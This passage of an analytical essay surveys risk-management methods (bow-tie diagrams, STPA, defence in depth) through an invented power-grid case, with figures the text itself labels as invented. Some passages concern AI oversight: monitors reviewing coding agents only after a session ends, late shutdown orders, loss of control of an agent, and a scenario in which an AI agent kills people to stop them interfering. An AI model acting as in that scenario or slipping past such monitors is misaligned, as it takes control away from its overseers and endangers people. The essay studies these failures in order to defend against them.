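The documents also gave a named controller the authority to widen a deployment but gave nobody the authority to narrow it. Similarly, Carlucci and colleagues could identify what enforces limits on an AI agent's access and commands, but not who writes those limits. If nobody is responsible for the limits as a whole, a reviewer can approve many small, reasonable exceptions without noticing how much the agent can now do.

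Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have people responsible for these duties and not disclose who they are. That is still a serious gap for an outsider who wants to know whether somebody can stop a dangerous deployment.

### Drawing a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram is a simple way to see where safeguards are missing. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers of AI agents deal with risk, participants drew one for a risk they had tried to reduce. They put the risk in the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and interviewers then asked what could block each path. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the diagram as a fault tree joined to an event tree, which branches forwards from an event to its possible consequences. Barriers on the left make the central event less likely, and barriers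 on the right reduce its harm.

A bow-tie for the grid case, with barriers in square brackets, might look like this:

```
CAUSES                                               CONSEQUENCES

poor testing --[compulsory tests]-+         +-[fast restart]--------> blackout deaths
                                  |         |
one product ---[second product]---+-BLACKOUT+-[proof]--[talks]------> war
                                  |         |
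heatwave ------[manual control]---+         +-[backup power]-[water]> epidemic
```

"Proof" means finding out what caused the blackout before accusing anyone, and "water" means emergency supplies. The drawing makes a path with no barriers easy to spot. It also shows that compulsory tests would protect against all three consequences, while emergency water would help with only one.

Which side a barrier belongs on depends on the central event. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example in which the event is an AI system providing information on how to make bioweapons. It lists censoring the model's output as a reactive barrier, which would go on the right. But a filter that blocks the answer prevents the event, so it belongs on the left. The filter would also clearly be preventive if the central event were an attack with the weapon.

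This matters when a different organisation is responsible for each outcome, because each tends to put its own outcome in the centre of the diagram. A defence ministry would draw the grid case with war in the middle and the blackout as one of many causes. The epidemic would be missing, and compulsory tests for dispatch software would be at the far left, two steps away from anything the ministry controls. A health ministry's diagram would leave out the war. Both diagrams could be accurate, but neither would show the full value of the tests, because each omits an outcome that the tests could help prevent.

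Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI developers try bow-tie diagrams because they are simple. They also warn that a diagram often just records what people already know, and that some finished diagrams would be useful to an attacker.

### Loops and shared weaknesses

A bow-tie diagram runs from left to right, so it can't show an effect that feeds back into its cause. In a more realistic version of the grid case, the war would damage power lines, which would prolong the blackout and close more clinics. A feedback loop can also weaken a barrier. If the dispatch system ran for three summers without trouble, operators might lay off the staff who knew how to run the grid by hand, which would make the fourth summer more dangerous.

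Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop of this kind in software development. An AI agent writes code, engineers add it to the company's codebase, and the agent reads that codebase before its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's judgements. If the agent makes a systematic mistake, that mistake can end up in the tests meant to catch it. Carlucci and colleagues derived this from a model of how the work fits together and have not confirmed that it happens in practice.

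Bow-ties also make barriers look more independent than they are. *The Role of Risk Modeling* includes one whose central event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Human oversight is among the barriers on the right, but losing control presumably means losing oversight too. In the grid case, the blackout threatens the telephones governments need for talks, the electricity clinics need, and the logs engineers need to prove that software caused the blackout.

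Suppose three barriers against an epidemic each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if half of each barrier's failures come from a fuel shortage that disables all three at once, they fail together about one time in 20. Multiplying the three failure rates would then underestimate the chance of losing all three barriers by a factor of about 50.

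Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that several AI safeguards checking the same decision provide little assurance if they rely on the same model, data, infrastructure or mistaken assumption. They suggest finding out whether the checks are independent instead of inferring it from their number. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI had many isolated test environments that all relied on one supporting service.

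### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an expert on safety engineering, developed the theory behind system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), and she and John Thomas published the standard handbook in 2018. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes the method as treating accidents as the result of inadequate control, not as chains of component failures. A loss can therefore occur while every component is working properly, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes this possibility as especially relevant to AI.

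An analyst first decides which losses to prevent, which states of the system could lead to them and where the system's boundary lies. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a machine. Next, the analyst asks how each order could be unsafe, and finally why that might happen. Many of the reasons involve a controller having an incorrect model of the process it controls.

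Koessler and Schuett give the example of an aeroplane's wheel brakes, where two automatic controllers both rely on readings of wheel speed. While the anti-skid system is working, the reading can drop to zero for a moment, and both controllers may misinterpret it in the same way even though neither has broken. A bow-tie diagram with the controllers as separate barriers would not show this problem, but a control diagram has an arrow from the same sensor to each of them.

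In the grid case, one of the most important orders is an operator's decision to take manual control. STPA considers four ways in which an order can be unsafe:

| Problem with the order | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The operator leaves the AI system running as it fails | The status screen gets its data from the same AI system |
| It is wrong in the circumstances | The operator takes over from a system that is working well | A false alarm |
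| It comes at the wrong time | The operator takes over after the lines have shut down | A manager has to approve the change |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The operator hands control back before the heatwave ends | Pressure to save money |

The last column does not list any software fault. An engineer could fix the original fault, and all four problems would still be there when the next fault occurred.

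Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an AI coding agent inside their generic developer. In their control structure, the controllers are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One unsafe command is a shutdown order issued too late, after the agent has produced harmful output. The safety team may have recognised the danger in time but had to wait for a decision procedure, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Testing the model would not reveal either problem, because both arise in the organisation around it.

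They used another technique, the functional resonance analysis method, to look for safeguards that weaken together. The company's policies set standards for the engineer, limits on the agent, requirements for code review and thresholds for monitoring. Suppose managers under pressure to work faster grant more exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything and leave the number of reviewers unchanged as the workload grows. Each change may be reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards, so a problem that one safeguard would once have caught could pass through all four.

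Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, had better access to real projects. They applied STPA to a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and platforms that generate images for storyboards. They found that the rules around an AI system can change its role. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the sepsis warnings, software meant to advise them is effectively in control. They also found that developers of image models often use data that another group collected earlier, and have no channel for reporting problems to that group.

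STPA can help assign responsibility because it links every unsafe order to a particular controller and a particular loss. Rismani and colleagues call the result a traceable chain of accountability from a harm to the people who can reduce it. In the grid case, the chain would run from the deaths in the war to whoever approved the dispatch software, even though that person works for an electricity company.

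STPA can also help identify technical safeguards. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using it to find hazards and then restricting where an agent's data can flow, so that certain unsafe actions become impossible rather than unlikely.

STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, and experts still disagree about whether it finds more causes of accidents than older methods or just different ones. Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bow-tie and using STPA for the complicated parts. STPA also doesn't show which problem to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the problems they found because they lack the operational data to estimate how likely or severe each one is.

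### What a safeguard is worth

All the figures in this example are invented. As before, the grid case has an expected loss of 35.2 deaths a year: 0.2 from the blackout itself, 30 from the war and 5 from the epidemic. If compulsory tests halved the chance of the blackout, they would prevent 17.6 expected deaths a year. But someone who assessed them only as protection for infrastructure would count just 0.1, because the deaths from the war and the epidemic are listed under other headings.

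Suppose also that the tests cost $16 million a year, and that each of three departments will pay up to $1 million for every expected death it can prevent under its own heading. The infrastructure department would offer at most $100,000, the health department $2.5 million and the defence department $15 million. None of them would buy the tests alone, but they would if they pooled their budgets, because their offers add up to $17.6 million.

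This argument for prioritizing spending on early causes depends on what else could lead to the same harm. Suppose wars from other causes add 300 expected deaths a year, for a total of 330. Halving the chance of escalation in every kind of crisis, for example through better emergency communication between governments, would then prevent 165 expected deaths a year.

| Measure | Infrastructure | War | Disease | Expected deaths saved a year |
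|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the blackout | 0.1 | 15 | 2.5 | 17.6 |
| Halve escalation after this blackout only | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Halve escalation from every cause | 0 | 165 | 0 | 165 |

If wars had no other causes, preventing the blackout would be slightly better than preventing escalation. Preventing escalation becomes better once other causes add more than 5.2 expected deaths a year. With the full 300, the escalation measure would be the better buy even at nine times the price of the tests. An analyst who looked only at the grid case would miss this, but in this example the outcome heading "war" draws attention to the other causes.

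Using both safeguards would prevent 175.1 expected deaths. This is less than 182.6, the sum of their separate effects, because the two safeguards would save some of the same people.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the escalation measure would halve the chance that a crisis turns into war. Nobody knows how to do that, whereas engineers know roughly how to test dispatch software at high demand. A government that paid for new telephone lines might get a much smaller effect. Even so, the escalation measure would match the tests if it made war only 5.3% less likely in every crisis. Breadth can also be a reason to act on early causes. If a single testing rule also covered AI systems in water companies, hospitals and railways, the 17.6 would be only part of its value.

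### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides safeguards by when they act. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone, or from leaving survivors who eventually die out.

They classify each risk three times, once for each layer. The origin of a risk describes how it gets past prevention, its scaling describes how it outruns the response, and its endgame describes how it overcomes resilience. Four of their examples are:

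| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading: many moderate steps | Vector: people carry it with them |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage: a few huge steps | Habitat: the environment can't support people |
| A conventional war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability: society loses an ability it needs to survive |
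| An AI agent learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering | Unseen | Leverage | Agency: somebody or something hunts down the survivors |

An outcome list would put both nuclear wars under one heading, but they require different safeguards. A more reliable warning system could stop the false alarm but would do little to end the conventional war. Choosing how to prevent a catastrophe therefore nearly always requires knowing its mechanism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how many people create the danger, whether they foresee it and whether they intend it.

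Resilience depends much more on the outcome than on its cause, so stored food helps after both an asteroid impact and a nuclear war. The exception is an attacker who wants everybody dead and deliberately pursues survivors. An isolated community might escape a virus because no infected person ever arrives, but such an attacker could search for the community.

Response falls between the two. To slow an epidemic, doctors have to know how it spreads but can often begin without knowing who released it. In the grid case, supplying clean water helps whatever the cause of the blackout, but some other responses depend heavily on the mechanism. If engineers don't realise that the dispatch software is at fault, they may restart the grid with the same software and lose it again. The government can't rule out an attack by its rival until someone works out what happened.

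The chance of extinction from a particular risk is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. Because these multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. If the values were, say, 20%, 50% and 10%, the chance of extinction would be 1%. Cutting *g* by ten percentage points would lower it to 0.8%, but cutting *e* by five would lower it to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times one could halve each number, rather than how many points one could cut. With a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and hard to change, so they would spend on deflection and food supplies and very little on response.

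For most risks they recommend spending on all three layers, because the easiest improvements in each get used up. They admit that this ignores how the layers affect each other. For example, travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment. The advice also applies only when the budget is large enough, since an organisation with little money may do better to strengthen one layer first.

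### An argument for each barrier

A diagram of barriers can be as misleading as a diagram of causal steps. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in their October 2026 preprint that each transition in a pathway needs its own evidence, as does each claim that a barrier would fail or hold. They illustrate this with a sequence in which technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery fail in turn. The order isn't fixed, and a pathway can bypass some barriers. For example, a criminal may use a system that follows its instructions perfectly, so better alignment with the user's wishes would not help.

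In their account of evaluation, a test can fail as a barrier because it misses a dangerous ability, because people misunderstand the result, or because managers understand it and go ahead anyway. In the grid case, a bow-tie would show only the label "compulsory tests", but that barrier works only if the tests include demand at heatwave levels, the regulator understands what a failure would do, and the regulator can forbid the purchase. Somebody would also have to check that operators couldn't switch to another untested product.

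They estimate no probabilities, so their analysis can show that a safeguard lacks a supporting argument but not how much risk it removes. They do use probability to explain how judgments of recovery measures can mislead. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of a catastrophe from which it would always recover and a 0.1% chance of one from which it never would. If we ignore the small chance of both happening, the country would recover from about 91% of catastrophes. If better prevention then lowered the chances to 0.5% and 0.09%, the recovery rate would fall to about 85%. The country would be safer, but officials judged by the recovery rate would appear to have done worse.

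### What the headings leave out

Slow harms are easy to miss. Meta's criteria leave gradual or partly repairable harms to other processes, and a bow-tie diagram needs a central event. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use asbestos as an example of harm that many people cause without realising it, since builders used it widely before anyone knew that it damaged people's health. With AI, people might hand over decisions one at a time until they could no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this need not involve a catastrophe, and they suggest keeping human expertise, alternative systems and the practical right to challenge decisions. An emergency team that waited for an event would never start work, so these safeguards may have to work long before there is a crisis.

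Some harms have no heading because nobody has thought of them or can yet test for them. Meta runs regular workshops to look for new outcomes and keeps a separate group of possible ones for research. This is better than leaving them out, but a possible outcome doesn't trigger the same tests and restrictions as an official one. Other conditions have no heading because they don't kill anyone directly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these risk factors and give regional wars as an example, since they can make governments less able to cooperate against other dangers. They also describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A list of runway hazards would probably have left out one of the causes, a terrorist attack at another airport. The attack had diverted traffic to the airport where the planes collided, and the congestion prevented planes from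 using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

Safeguards can also fail when information has to pass from one group to another. In the grid case, engineers at the electricity companies might know within a day that software had failed, while officials elsewhere were preparing to accuse a rival state. "Proof before accusation" works only if the engineers' evidence reaches those officials quickly, in a form they trust. It's possible that nobody would arrange this, because the energy regulator could reasonably see foreign policy as outside its job, and the foreign ministry could see software the same way. Carlucci and colleagues find a smaller version of this problem inside AI companies. Monitoring systems often review an agent's work only after it has finished a session, so even if both the monitors and the code reviewers do their jobs, a warning may arrive after the reviewers have accepted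 the code.

People who prefer a narrow list can fairly reply that companies act on it. Meta's list has three domains, and a bad result in any of them can hold up a release. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published governance of their generic developer. A manager given all 50 unranked might well fix the easy ones and stop. Adding slow harms, risk factors and handovers to the main list could also weaken it, because a company can't easily block a model on the grounds that it might contribute to bad global governance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that free-riding, for example, may keep anyone from carrying out a good policy once it is found.

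The reply justifies a short list of headings, but it doesn't justify letting each owner count only the benefits under their own heading. In the invented example, all three departments acted promptly and spent their money carefully, but none bought the tests. Adding more headings would not have helped. The departments needed someone with a budget for causes that appear under more than one heading. That person could have spent the $16 million and counted all 17.6 deaths.
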